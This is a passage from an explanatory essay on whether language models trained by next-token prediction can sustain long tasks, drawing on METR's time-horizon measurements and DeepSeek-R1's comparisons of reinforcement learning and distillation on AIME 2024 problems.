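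Whether training adds new skills or only makes existing ones more reliable matters less for long tasks. If a base model gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it completes a 20-step solution in 12% of attempts, so 64 attempts will almost certainly include a success. For a 200-step solution, the chance falls to less than one in a billion, and no practical number of attempts will help. Raising the accuracy of each step to 99% gives a 13% chance of completing all 200. Training that only makes existing skills more reliable can therefore let a model complete much longer tasks. The base model could match it only if something checked each part before the next one began.

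### Tasks that take people hours

The best evidence that language models can now sustain long pieces of work comes from METR's time horizons, which are the task lengths at which models succeed half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a time horizon of about an hour. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) puts an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current test set has too few tasks that long.

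A model that completes half of such tasks still fails the other half, and most of METR's tasks involve software, where an agent can test its work. But a model can't complete work that takes a person two days by producing tokens that are locally plausible but don't advance the task. Its successes are therefore strong evidence against the idea that producing output one token at a time rules out coherent behaviour over many steps.

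It is much weaker evidence about next-token prediction as a training objective, because developers also train such models with reinforcement learning, and the models reason in writing and use tools. Measuring what each of these contributes would require testing the same network with and without it. The closest comparisons in *DeepSeek-R1* are in mathematics. The table gives the percentage of AIME 2024 problems solved on the first attempt.

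| Model | Training after pre-training | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | None | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 47.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Next-token prediction on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 72.6 |

The first two rows show how much reinforcement learning changed one network. The trained model also wrote far longer answers, so the rows don't show how much of the gain came from better choices and how much from more computation. Computation alone probably explains little of it. When DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers from GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, the score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

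The last two rows compare ways of training a smaller network. DeepSeek fine-tuned the distilled model on 800,000 examples produced with DeepSeek-R1 and used no reinforcement learning on it. The distilled model learned to predict the next token in another model's reasoning, and it did much better than the network trained with rewards. Yue and colleagues found that a smaller model distilled in the same way also solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they tried. Next-token prediction can evidently teach a network to reason through a long problem when the training text contains such reasoning.

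That text came from a model that had learned by reinforcement learning, much as AlphaGo Zero's network learned to predict a player that searched. People seldom write down every false start, so ordinary text contains fewer examples of them. Base models released since late 2024 may also have been trained on the output of reasoning models, which makes it harder to tell how much of their ability comes from human writing. DeepSeek therefore repeated its experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, before the first reasoning models. After reinforcement learning, it solved 22.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version. Reinforcement learning can therefore work on a model whose training text predates reasoning models.

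A good student can solve an AIME problem in minutes. The same comparison on METR's longer tasks would be harder to interpret, because a base model might fail just because it didn't follow the instructions or used its tools incorrectly.
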